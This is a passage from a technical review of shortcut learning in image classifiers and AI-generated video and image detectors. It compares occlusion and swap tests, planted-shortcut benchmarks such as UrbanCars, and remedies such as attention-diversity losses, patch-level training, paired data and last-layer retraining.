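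OSCAR produces one map for a whole data set, which can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. Its successor, in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), makes a map for each image and groups similar ones. The researchers used these maps to scale the patches' value vectors up or down in a vision transformer. On images of birds with misleading backgrounds, this narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups by 9.7 points and raised accuracy by 3.7 points. They caution that the maps are not ground truth about causes.

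Both methods need a named attribute and a training set in which that attribute is independent of the label. For a detector suspected of relying on faces, the real and fake videos would need to have the same proportion of edited faces.

### Occlusion and its artefacts

A more direct test of reliance is to change a region and record the output. Occlusion does this by covering part of the image, for instance with a black square, and can hide a single patch or a whole background. But a covered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the cover rather than what it hides.

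Achara and colleagues ran into this problem when they covered an eighth of each image. On the bird photographs, covering the regions their maps linked to the task lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.5 points. Covering the regions linked to the shortcut raised it by 1.3 points, and covering regions chosen mostly at random lowered it by 8.7 points. Some random covers will have hidden part of the bird, so the 8.7-point drop is not entirely an artefact. With smaller squares, random covering sometimes reduced accuracy more than targeted covering, so the researchers call their occlusion tests inconclusive.

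Shuffling a region's pixels, as Viviano and colleagues did, also has a side effect. It keeps the overall brightness and colours but turns the region into noise, which a forgery detector may react to because it checks for unusual fine texture. Replacing the region with realistic content avoids both problems and lets the experimenter choose whether the new content is real or fake.

### Swapping the face and the background

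A swap test for a video detector needs four versions of a clip, one for each combination of real or fake face and real or fake background. The output is the score for "fake" minus the score for "real", so a positive number means the detector labels the clip fake. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Face | Background | Fake-minus-real score |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | Fake | 4 |
| Fake | Real | 3.6 |
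| Real | Fake | −3 |
| Real | Real | −3.4 |

Changing the face from real to fake raises the score by 7 with either background, while changing the background from real to fake raises it by 0.4 with either face. The detector therefore decides almost entirely from the face, and would still do so if its attention map gave the face and the background equal weight. When only the background is forged, it labels the clip as real with about 95% confidence.

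Two versions of the clip would not be enough. Suppose another detector flags a forgery in either region, scoring 4 for all three clips with a fake part and −3.4 for the fully real one. If an experimenter restores only the background of the fully fake clip, the score stays at 4, and the detector seems to ignore the background. But when the face is real, forging the background raises the score by 7.4. Occlusion can likewise miss a region that the detector uses whenever another region contains evidence for the same answer.

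Swaps also leave artefacts, which are a particular problem for a forgery detector because it may have learned to detect the seam around a pasted face. Suppose the seam adds 2 to the scores of the two mixed clips in the table, making them 5.6 and −1. Forging the background then appears to lower the score by 1.6 when the face is fake and raise it by 2.4 when the face is real. The average effect of the background is still 0.4, and that of the face is still 7, because the seam adds 2 to one of the two differences in each average and subtracts 2 from the other.

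The seam therefore doesn't bias the averages if it has the same effect on both mixed clips. It can still bias the separate effects, which could make a detector that relies on faces look as if it also checks backgrounds. One control is to cut out and repaste the face in all four versions, including the two unmixed ones, so that every clip has a seam.

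## Does the model lose the shortcut or pick up another one?

Training with an attention-diversity loss can replace one shortcut with another. The loss constrains where the model attends, but not what information it uses from those regions. If a cue is present throughout the frame, such as the faint pattern left by compression, the model can spread its attention as widely as the loss requires and still base its decision on that cue.

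The attention formula even favours such a cue. Suppose the value of token j is g + l_j, where g is the same in every token and l_j belongs to position j alone. The attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is

Σ_j a_j(g + l_j) = g + Σ_j a_j l_j

Every attention map passes on g at full strength, but it passes on a local cue only in proportion to the weight at that cue's position. Suppose a frame has four regions, and an edit leaves a signal of size 3 in the face and a trace, g, of size 1 in every region. A head with 0.7 of its weight on the face passes on the face signal at size 2.1 and the trace at size 1. As in the earlier two-cue example, each signal's share of the logit grows with the square of its size, so the trace supplies about 18%. With even attention, the face signal shrinks to 0.75 and the trace supplies 64%. With two heads, one peaking on the face and one on the torso,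 the trace supplies 31%.

A real network could make up for the face's lost attention weight by enlarging the face's values. Spreading attention also need not weaken the local evidence in a fully synthetic frame, because every region contains some. But when only part of the frame is forged, spreading attention tends to make the model rely more on whatever the regions have in common.

### Two planted shortcuts

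Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested whether removing one shortcut strengthens another. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the scene matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. A sedan usually appears in an urban scene, such as an alley, with an urban object, such as a fire hydrant, while a truck usually appears in a country scene, such as a forest road, with a country object, such as a cow. The two matches are independent, so neither the scene nor the object matches the car in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 of the 8,000. The test images contain all combinations equally often.

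The table gives accuracy on images mixed as in training, followed by the drop in percentage points when one or both cues mislead.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Drop, scene misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout | 97.8 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| EIIL, reference network trained for 1 pass | 95.5 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
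| EIIL, reference network trained for 2 passes | 95.5 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
| GroupDRO, scene labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Under ordinary training, accuracy falls to 28.4% when both cues mislead, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This drop of 69.2 points is much larger than the drops from each misleading cue alone added together, because the network can still use the other cue when only one misleads. A test that changed one cue at a time would have badly underestimated the network's reliance on shortcuts.

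GroupDRO gives the most weight to the group of training images on which the model currently performs worst, so it needs labels for the cues that define the groups. With labels for the scene alone, it cut the drop for the scene to 4.2 points but more than doubled the drop for the object. Labels for the object alone had the opposite effect. Another method discards images until the labelled groups are equal in size. With only object labels, it almost quadrupled the drop for the scene, to 60.2 points.

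EIIL needs no cue labels because it infers the groups from a briefly trained reference network. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the scene in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The reference network therefore exposes mainly the scene cue after one pass and more of the object cue after two, which explains why the two versions of EIIL have opposite faults.

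Of the methods in the table, Cutout and CutMix are the most like an attention-diversity loss. Cutout blanks out a random square, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. Both choose the region without regard to the cues in it. Cutout had little effect, while CutMix tripled the drop for the scene and halved the drop for the object, probably because almost any rectangle contains some scenery but few contain the whole object.

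When a training method made a model rely less on one cue, the model's reliance on the other rarely rose by the same amount. EIIL and GroupDRO increased reliance on one cue, but they still did better than ordinary training when both cues were misleading.

### The carton watermark

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the validation photographs do. They put a similar translucent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average fall across all the models they tabulate was 10.7 points. Versions of CLIP that had never trained on ImageNet still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably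 because the web images they learned from include watermarked cartons.

The evidence that the model swaps one shortcut for another is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Repainting the training images in random styles, which reduces reliance on texture, increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, and varying the backgrounds did the same. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 6-point difference amounts to three images. The drop in accuracy that the watermark caused over all classes hardly changed. It was 25.4 points originally, 25.9 with repainting and 25.0 with varied backgrounds.

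The trade-off was larger in a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion images. With only its last layer retrained on ImageNet, it lost 19.8 points of accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, while a transformer trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But when the background came from another class, it lost 10.4 points and the ImageNet-only transformer lost 5.4. A detector built on a large pretrained encoder, such as UNITE, could similarly become more robust to one change and less robust to another.

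Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several classification layers on the same features. One layer is trained on the original images, and each of the others on images in which the researchers have altered one known cue, for instance by swapping the scene. Another layer estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the other layers' scores accordingly. On UrbanCars, this cut the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9. On ImageNet, it cut the accuracy lost to the watermark from 25.4 points to 6.2 and the loss from misleading backgrounds from 5.2 to 3.8, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The loss on repainted images fell only from 69.4 points to 61.0.

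The method requires someone to name the shortcuts in advance and produce images with those shortcuts altered. On UrbanCars, it used exact outlines of the car and the object, and the researchers used validation images labeled for both cues to decide when to stop training.

Later methods that need less information have been less accurate than Last Layer Ensemble. When both cues mislead, ordinary training classifies 28.4% of UrbanCars images correctly, and the figures for Last Layer Ensemble imply 90.8%. On a roughly comparable measure, *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 71.6% without using labels for the cues, and *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 80.0%.

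### Static cues that remain in the person

In action recognition, researchers removed a shortcut in the background and found another in the foreground. Some methods reduce reliance on the scene by pasting the people or moving areas from each training video onto other backgrounds. But the pasted regions also contain static cues, such as a swimsuit or a guitar, which can suggest an action without any motion.

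Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background and the Foreground*, measured how much models rely on both kinds of cue. They put the people from test videos onto unrelated backgrounds. Then they took one frame from each new video and repeated it, which removed the motion but kept the clothes and equipment. A model that recognises actions by their motion should do well on the moving videos and badly on the frozen ones.

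The table gives accuracy in percent for a small video transformer on HMDB51, a collection of clips showing 51 actions. ActorCutMix and FAME are background-swapping methods. The last column counts clips that the model got right when they moved and wrong when frozen.

| Training | Moving, new background | Frozen, new background | Right only when moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9 | 20.5 | 27.8 |
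| ActorCutMix | 46.8 | 22.1 | 28.1 |
| FAME | 51.4 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| StillMix | 51.8 | 13.4 | 40.3 |

FAME gained 7.5 points on the moving videos, but about three quarters of this gain came from clips that the model could also classify from a single frame. Across three data sets and two network types, the two background-swapping methods raised accuracy on frozen videos in 10 of 12 comparisons. In most cases, they also increased the share of clips that the model classified correctly only when the video was moving.

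StillMix, from the same group, selects cues by type instead of by location. It trains a network on single frames and collects the frames it classifies most confidently, since those must contain strong static cues. It then blends these frames into videos of other actions without changing the videos' labels, which makes the static cues unreliable wherever they appear in the picture. An attention-diversity loss cannot separate motion from clothing this way, because both occupy the same patches.

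### No direct test of attention diversity

No published study appears to have tested an attention-diversity loss on UrbanCars or any other dataset with several known shortcuts. The claim that such a loss replaces one shortcut with another is therefore only an inference from the attention formula and from how other methods behave.

UrbanCars would be a demanding test. The square around the car covers a quarter of the image and the square around the second object about 6%, so an even attention map would put more than two thirds of its weight on the scene. If attention determined what the model relies on, spreading it would make the model rely more on the scene. A diversity loss might instead make some heads attend more closely to the car. Comparing the three drops with and without the loss would show which effect was larger.

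The closest existing experiment used one planted shortcut. Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, penalise similarity between heads in their input gradients instead of their attention maps. For each head, they compute how the model's top score would change with each token's features if only that head passed the effect on. The penalty is

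L_div = (1/N) Σ_{i≠j} Σ_n c²_{n,i,j}

where N is the number of tokens and c_{n,i,j} is the cosine similarity between the gradients of heads i and j at token n. Gradients describe what affects the score, so this penalty is closer to reliance than a penalty on attention weights.

One training set, introduced by Shah and colleagues, consisted of stacked images of digits and vehicles. The vehicle was the correct cue, and the digit matched it 90% of the time. On test images where the digit carried no information, the penalty raised accuracy from 56.9% to 62.3%. On birds with misleading backgrounds, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 83.9%, which is within the variation between runs.

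The model still had the shortcut after training with the penalty. Most of its heads predicted either the vehicle or the digit but not both, whereas the heads of an ordinary transformer were more mixed. Diversity among the heads made the shortcut easier to remove, but someone still had to identify the heads that used it. When the researchers kept only the head that did best on labelled validation images from the new conditions, accuracy rose to 70.1% on the stacked images and 88.0% on the birds. They describe these figures as an upper bound, because a user will not normally have labelled images from the new conditions.

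### A trace left by the editing program

Forgery detectors offer the best evidence that a cue covering the whole frame can become a shortcut. Many current inpainting programs, which replace part of an image with generated content, pass the entire image through an autoencoder. This network compresses the image and then reconstructs it, losing some fine detail everywhere, so even the unedited parts carry a faint trace of the program.

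Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested 14 published detectors and two commercial services on matched images with the same generated content, with and without this trace outside the edited region. When the trace was absent, the services' accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 55%, close to chance. One published detector, designed to avoid biases in its training data, fell from 97.6% to 58.4%. A few detectors hardly changed, but only because they were already close to chance on the ordinary edits.

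They also tested the effects of the trace and the edit separately on one detector whose accuracy had fallen from 94.2% to 55.4%. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs as fake, but 91% of photographs that had passed through the autoencoder and contained nothing generated. It flagged 89% of ordinary edits and 11% of the same edits without the trace. It was 94.9% accurate when given only the unedited part of each ordinary edit, slightly better than with the whole image.

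B-Free, another detector built to avoid such biases, was a partial exception. It kept 81.1% accuracy without the trace, but only 56% when the edit covered at most a fifth of the image, as most edits did. The best of four networks trained on images without the trace reached only 75.3%, so the edited content contains some evidence, but it is much harder to learn than the trace.

These detectors did not use attention-diversity losses, but such a loss would not have prevented them from using the trace, because heads attending to different parts of the picture could all detect it.

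### What a good score on background edits can mean

A detector can label a background edit correctly either because it has found the edit or because it has picked up a trace that the editing program left over the whole frame. Both would produce the same score, so Kundu and colleagues' 100% on AVID clips does not show which one happened. They attribute the improvement to attention heads that cover more of the frame, but the heads could do that in either case.

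AVID could leave a trace of this kind. According to the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), it extends text-guided image-inpainting models with components that keep the result consistent over time. Nobody appears to have tested whether its clips carry a trace outside the edited area, or whether UNITE responds to one.

UNITE may not have learned exactly the trace that Nebioglu and colleagues describe. The fakes in its main training set were face manipulations and game footage rather than the output of inpainting models. It also resizes every frame before encoding it, which may weaken fine traces. But it could have learned a broader rule from the game graphics, such as treating unusually smooth fine texture as a sign of forgery, and that rule might also apply to AVID's clips.

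Two tests would help distinguish between the explanations. Experimenters could show the detector only the unedited part of each clip. If the "fake" score stayed high, the detector would be using something other than the edit. They could also pass authentic videos through the program's autoencoder without editing them. A detector that had learned to find forged backgrounds should still classify these videos as real.

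### Where the clips came from

Cues that cover the whole frame can also come from how researchers assemble a benchmark. The real clips usually come from one or two collections and the fakes from several generators, so a detector can do well by recognising a clip's source. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence "corpus identity" and measures it on four benchmarks.

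A video file stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames, and records the type of each. In one of their tests, a simple classifier given only the number of frames of each type, and no image content, separated real from generated clips with an AUC between 0.839 and 0.999. Encoding every clip with the same settings and comparing the same number of frames lowered the AUC to chance on one benchmark, but only to 0.61–0.63 on the others.

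A detector given only pixels has no access to these counts, but it can still pick up the frame rate and compression that affect them. ReStraV, which measures how smoothly a video's features change over time, had an AUC of 0.85 on one benchmark's clips as distributed, but only 0.60 when all the clips had the same format and frame rate. Its features separated two collections of real video almost as well, with an AUC of 0.59.

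UNITE's largest test comes from GenVideo, one of the four benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues assembled for DeMamba. Cakiroglu and colleagues report that GenVideo distributes its real MSR-VTT clips at 3 frames per second instead of the original 25 to 30. If Kundu and colleagues used this copy, a ten-second real clip has 30 frames, not 250, and needs about as much padding as a four-second fake. Clip length would then be a weaker cue than the original frame rate suggests. But UNITE samples every other frame, so successive samples would be two thirds of a second apart in the real clips and a quarter of a second apart in most fakes. The classes would therefore still differ, because anything that moves would jump further between samples in the real clips, wherever it was in the frame.

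A detector that recognises a source can wrongly flag real videos from elsewhere. The researchers set each detector to flag 5% of the real clips in its own benchmark, then tested it on other collections. A detector using one set of WaveRep features flagged 81% of the MSR-VTT clips after training on one benchmark and all of them after training on another. ReStraV flagged 28% and 90%, respectively. The MSR-VTT clips have a low frame rate and small frames, as many generated clips do, so the detectors may have learned how generated clips are processed, what their own benchmark's real clips look like, or both.

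### Visible watermarks

Some commercial generators stamp a visible mark on their videos. Unlike a compression trace, the mark covers only a small area, so a detector that attends only to faces might never use it. A loss that spreads attention over several regions could lead the detector to use the mark as a new shortcut.

*RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) measured how much ten models rely on watermarks. The training data contained real clips without watermarks and generated clips with them. The models' detection rate fell by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points when the generated test clips had no watermarks. Adding a watermark to real clips lowered accuracy on them by 2.6 to 9.0 points for nine of the models, while the tenth improved slightly. As a control, the researchers altered an area of the same size that contained no watermark, which lowered scores by at most 2 points.

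The best model detected 78.4% of generated clips with watermarks and still detected 69.3% without them, so watermarks were one cue among several. The effect was largest for Sora 2, at 11 to 14 points, and its watermark is prominent.

### When a whole-frame trace is valid evidence

A defender of these detectors could reply that a trace spread over the frame is not necessarily a shortcut. In a fully synthetic video, a detector should use traces of the generator in every region. A loss that encourages a model to gather this evidence from the whole frame would then be working as intended, even if all the heads detected the same trace.

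Results from WaveRep, which looks for fine traces of generation in the pixels, support this reply. Cakiroglu and colleagues fitted the same simple classifier to its scores on two benchmarks with different real collections and generators. The AUCs were 0.996 and 0.981, and fell to 0.971 and 0.970 after they converted all the clips to the same format. The scores barely separated two real collections (AUC 0.534), so WaveRep was probably not relying on where the clips came from. WaveRep had been trained on two of the five generators in the second benchmark, which may have helped it there.

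The answer depends on whether a trace comes from generation itself or from processing that real videos can also undergo. Processing alone can produce the autoencoder trace, since authentic photographs acquire it without any generated content. The trace might still be useful where authentic images rarely pass through an autoencoder, but it cannot establish that something in the picture is fake.

Even a valid trace can disappear. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. The study simulated repeated reposting on social media and removed several source cues by matching the lengths of real and fake clips and deleting file metadata. With the threshold set to flag 1% of real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

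WaveRep caught the most, at 14.1%. Its AUC was 0.98 on an existing benchmark and 0.93 on the new videos before the simulated reposting, so unfamiliar generators and subjects had little effect on it. After five rounds of compression, its AUC was close to 0.5. Another detector, D3, which measures changes in features over time, had an AUC near 0.69 throughout. But its false alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points when real videos had ordinary camera faults, such as a lens drifting in and out of focus.

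Unlike a detector that had learned to recognise its training collection, WaveRep declined because compression erased the evidence it uses, and better training on the same evidence cannot bring that back. WaveRep treated missing traces as a sign that a video was real, much as a face-centred detector treats an unedited face. At its standard threshold, it labelled 99.5% of the real videos correctly but caught only 11.9% of the fakes.

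## What other remedies exist, and how do they compare?

An attention-diversity loss can be used without changing the training data or knowing which cue is the shortcut. Most alternatives change the data, the unit the loss is applied to, or the final classifier. They usually need more information in advance, such as which patches are synthetic, which real video each fake came from, or a small data set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

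### Panoptic Patch Learning

In a fully generated image, every patch comes from the generator, so any patch could reveal that the image is generated. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better* (2025) by copying one random patch across the whole image. Detectors still reached 90% accuracy on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of eight generators in the GenImage benchmark.

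Ordinary detectors make little use of this redundancy. Masking a single patch cut their accuracy by 18.7% on average (±4.1%). Yang and colleagues call this few-patch bias. Their explanation, which resembles gradient starvation, is that once a few easy patches have lowered the loss, the network learns little from the rest.

To measure each patch's effect, they take δ, the score for "synthetic" minus the score for "real", and compute

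effect of patch (i, j) = δ(image) − δ(image with that patch set to zero)

This applies the definition of reliance to one patch. In ordinary detectors, a few patches had large effects and most had small ones. The effects were spread over more patches in DRCT, which also generalised better than UnivFD, a CLIP-based detector.

The measure has the usual weaknesses of occlusion. To compare detectors, Yang and colleagues also rescale each effect to e^(effect − largest effect), which makes the results depend on the size of the scores. Effects of 4 and 0 become 1 and 0.02. A detector whose scores were all half as large would make the same decisions, but its effects would become 1 and 0.14, so it would seem to use its patches more evenly.

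To counter the bias, Panoptic Patch Learning first runs real photographs through Stable Diffusion, which returns near-copies that contain the generator's traces. It then replaces a random half of each photograph's patches with their reconstructed versions and labels the result fake. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so 128 of them contain traces. These composites replace about 90% of the fake training images. A detector that checks only a few fixed positions will often find authentic patches there.

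The other change is a contrastive loss on pairs of patch tokens:

L_con = Σ_{i≠j} [Y d² + (1 − Y) max(0, α − d²)]

Here d is the distance between tokens i and j, Y is 1 if both patches are real or both synthetic and 0 otherwise, and α is 1. Two tokens at a distance of 0.6 add 0.36 to the loss if their labels match and 0.64 if they differ. The total loss is 0.3 L_con + 0.7 L_CE. An attention-diversity loss makes the heads differ from each other, whereas this loss makes the tokens of all synthetic patches similar, which rewards the network for finding traces in each patch. It needs a label for every patch, which the composites provide.

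The version built on CLIP, trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 97.2% accuracy over the eight GenImage generators, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 95.8%. The table shows the results of changing one part of Yang and colleagues' method.

| Version | Mean accuracy on GenImage (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2 |
| Replaced patches of 28 pixels | 97.6 |
| Replaced patches of 112 pixels | 96.6 |
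| Replaced patches always in the upper half | 95.0 |
| Replaced patches always in the left half | 94.3 |
| Replaced patches always in the right half | 90.0 |
| InfoNCE, another contrastive loss | 95.8 |
| Cosine distance in the contrastive loss | 92.8 |
| 10% of patches removed instead of replaced | 88.5 |
| 15% removed | 94.2 |
| 20% removed | 89.1 |

Random positions beat every fixed arrangement. There is no obvious reason why the right half should be 4 points worse than the left, or why removing 15% of the patches should work much better than removing 10% or 20%. Results may vary by several points between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Yang and colleagues also found that the composites and the contrastive loss each helped on their own and worked best together.

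The method did much worse on Chameleon, a collection of images from websites. The CLIP version had an overall accuracy of 63.9% and flagged only 17.3% of the fakes. A version built on DINOv2 flagged 64.7% of the fakes but also misclassified almost a third of the real images. Training on all of GenImage raised overall accuracy to 69.3% for the CLIP version and 72.1% for the DINOv2 version.

Using more patches gives little protection if processing has weakened the same trace in all of them. A detector trained on the composites may also learn to treat an autoencoder's trace as proof of forgery. It would then probably flag an authentic photograph that someone had passed through an image generator's autoencoder without changing its content.

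### A separate loss for each crop

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Closer*, get a similar effect without a contrastive loss. They cut up to 64 crops of 64 by 64 pixels from an image and give each crop the image's label and its own classification loss. At test time, they average the crops' probabilities.

The separate losses matter because an average can hide errors. Suppose the correct label leads by 6 on one crop and trails by 2 on another. Averaging the scores first gives a lead of 2 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.13, so training has little left to correct. Separate losses average 1.06, nearly all of it from the crop that the model got wrong. (The experiments used focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well.)

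The table gives mean accuracy on GenImage in percent, again after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Network | Whole image | Crops, one loss per image | Crops, one loss per crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Xception | 79.4 | 80.2 | 95.2 |
| Swin-T | 77.8 | 77.7 | 93.6 |

Cropping alone made almost no difference. Part of the gain seems to come from image resolution, since ResNet-50 and Xception reached only about 85% when the researchers shrank each image before cropping it.

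These figures are not fully reliable, because Zhang and colleagues chose some of the saved models, including the ResNet-50 with 95.4%, by their results on the test data. They warn that the comparison doesn't establish a gain. For one Xception model, choosing a different saved version moved the Chameleon score from 68.0% to 71.3%. This kind of selection would need a far larger effect on GenImage to explain the gaps of 15 to 23 points, but the true size of the gain is unknown. On Chameleon, the best version flagged only 37.6% of the fakes.

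The method also assumes that the whole image is synthetic. In a face-swapped frame, it would label crops of the untouched wall fake.

### Hiding the regions a detector uses

In *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection by Primary Region Regularization*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2023) black out the parts of the face that face-swap detectors focus on most. One detector concentrated on the nose, while another, trained on a different kind of forgery, concentrated on the lips. Grad-CAM maps from three detectors were above zero over only 11% to 21% of the image.

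The researchers merge the three detectors' maps into one map per training image. During training, they show the new network the masked image about half of the time, hiding a random share of the highlighted area each time. The attention-guided blurring in Zhao and colleagues' network works on the same principle but uses the network's own attention maps to choose the regions.

Cheng and colleagues trained five networks on FaceForensics++ and tested them on three other collections of face forgeries. Masking guided by Grad-CAM raised every network's average AUC across the three collections, by 3.0 to 8.8 points, with a mean of 6.1. Masking random rectangles raised it by only 1.7 points on average and slightly lowered it for one network. So it matters which regions the masks cover, even though Grad-CAM only approximates which regions a network relies on. But the average AUCs with Grad-CAM masking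 were still only 66% to 72%, far too low for reliable detection.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, choose the regions by altering the image and measuring how the classifier's output changes. For each training image, they pick a competing class, such as "coot" for a photograph of a goose. A greedy search then removes regions one by one. At each step, it picks the region whose removal most favours the competing class and which best supports the correct class when shown alone. They keep a set of regions only if weakening it narrows the correct class's lead without changing the predicted class. They fill these regions with a mixture of blurred, low-frequency and average-colour content, and train on the altered image with its original label.

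On ImageNet, this method raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 79.0% to 81.5% on ordinary photographs and from 37.1% to 40.8% on ImageNet-R. A ResNet-101 gained only 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on ordinary photographs. CLIP with a frozen encoder gained the most, rising from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R. Most of that gain came from the mixed filling, since the same search without it reached only 34.8%.

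Choosing the regions with Grad-CAM gave 31.7% on the same test, which is no real improvement. On a smaller data set, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by about a point. The main ablation has no version with random regions, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the search from that of training on partly blurred images. The search also makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

Masks of this kind remove local cues, but not a trace that covers the whole frame.

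### Paired real and fake videos

A data set can make a cue useless by giving it the same value in a fake and in the real video from which the fake was made. Suppose a linear model puts weight w on a cue s that both clips share, such as the lighting. A training step on the pair changes w in proportion to

(1 − p_fake)s − (1 − p_real)s = (p_real − p_fake)s

where p_fake and p_real are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct labels. At the start, both are 0.5 and the two terms cancel. Later, they cancel whenever the model is equally confident about both clips. If the real clip is missing, the fake's term has nothing to cancel it, and the model can learn that this lighting means "fake".

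In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues used their detector, GenD, to test the effect of pairing. They drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FaceForensics++, with equal numbers of real and fake videos in both kinds. The paired sets included the real source video of every fake, and the unpaired sets included none of the sources.

Training with pairs raised the mean AUC over 14 test sets from 85.3% to 90.0%. The AUC rose on all 14, but the gain was much larger on Celeb-DF (81.0% to 91.5%) than on DFDC (79.7% to 80.4%). Models trained without pairs fitted their training data faster but did worse on validation videos, as they would if they were learning shared features of the scene instead of the edit. The same pattern appeared with a second encoder and two other training sets.

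GenD also includes two loss terms that act on the features of whole images. One pulls the features of same-class images together, and the other spreads the features of all images over the surface of a sphere. These terms raised the mean AUC by 0.3 to 0.9 points, depending on the encoder, so the choice of training videos mattered more.

Pairing can't remove a cue that differs within a pair, such as the person's identity in a face swap. When Yermakov and colleagues examined GenD's 300 worst errors, they found clusters of Black people, Asian people and people wearing glasses. They suspect that the training data contain too few people from these groups.

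Pairing also has a drawback for a detector like UNITE. Face-swap pairs don't differ in the background, so teaching the detector about backgrounds would require pairs that do. GenD avoids the problem by cropping every frame to the face, but this means it can't detect background edits.

Fully synthetic video has no source clip to pair it with, but researchers can make a matching fake from a real video. *Seeing What Matters* passes real videos through a generator's autoencoder and labels the reconstructions fake, so both videos in a pair show the same scene. On four newer generators, this raised mean balanced accuracy from 71.0% to 88.2%. Accuracy rose to 91.8% when the real video's low-frequency, horizontal and vertical detail was also copied into the fake, leaving only diagonal fine detail to tell them apart.

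Pairing did not protect the resulting detector, WaveRep, against repeated compression. A designer who considers the autoencoder trace a shortcut could instead pass the real clip through the autoencoder too. Both clips would then have the same trace, so it wouldn't help to separate them.

### Retraining the last layer

A network can learn the right cue but still base its decision on the wrong one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on bird images in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst combination of bird and background. With plain grey backgrounds at test time, its accuracy on the worse of the two bird types was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. A network trained on images in which the background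 always matched the bird scored 38.4% on the worst combination and 94% on the worse bird type with grey backgrounds.

Their remedy is to freeze the network and fit only a new last layer on a small data set in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. In the two-cue example, z₁ would then have the right sign for half the examples and the wrong sign for the rest, so its training steps would cancel, while those for z₂ would add up. The method takes minutes, but someone has to know the shortcut and label enough examples to build the balanced set. Last Layer Ensemble has a similar requirement.

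Retraining the last layer depends on what the frozen network has learned, as *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also notes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that stacked a digit and a vehicle. A new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it always matched. When they used pictures of clothes, which are easier to learn, instead of vehicles, the new layer succeeded even if the digit always matched. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report that on medical data the method can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

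For forgery detection, the frozen features may be the main obstacle. Yermakov and colleagues' detector had a mean AUC of 76.0% when they trained only a linear layer on top of CLIP, and 90.3% when they also adjusted a tiny fraction of the encoder's parameters. *Seeing What Matters* found a similar gap with DINOv2, where balanced accuracy was 78.8% with a new linear layer and 91.8% after training the whole network. Neither test used a last layer fitted to balanced data, but both suggest that a linear layer can't make good use of the traces of forgery in general-purpose features.

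### Classifiers trained to disagree

When nobody knows the shortcut, one option is to train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on a set of unlabelled examples, and then choose among them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied two such methods, D-BAT and DivDis. If P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of "fake" from two classifiers, D-BAT adds the loss

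−log[P₁(1 − P₂) + (1 − P₁)P₂]

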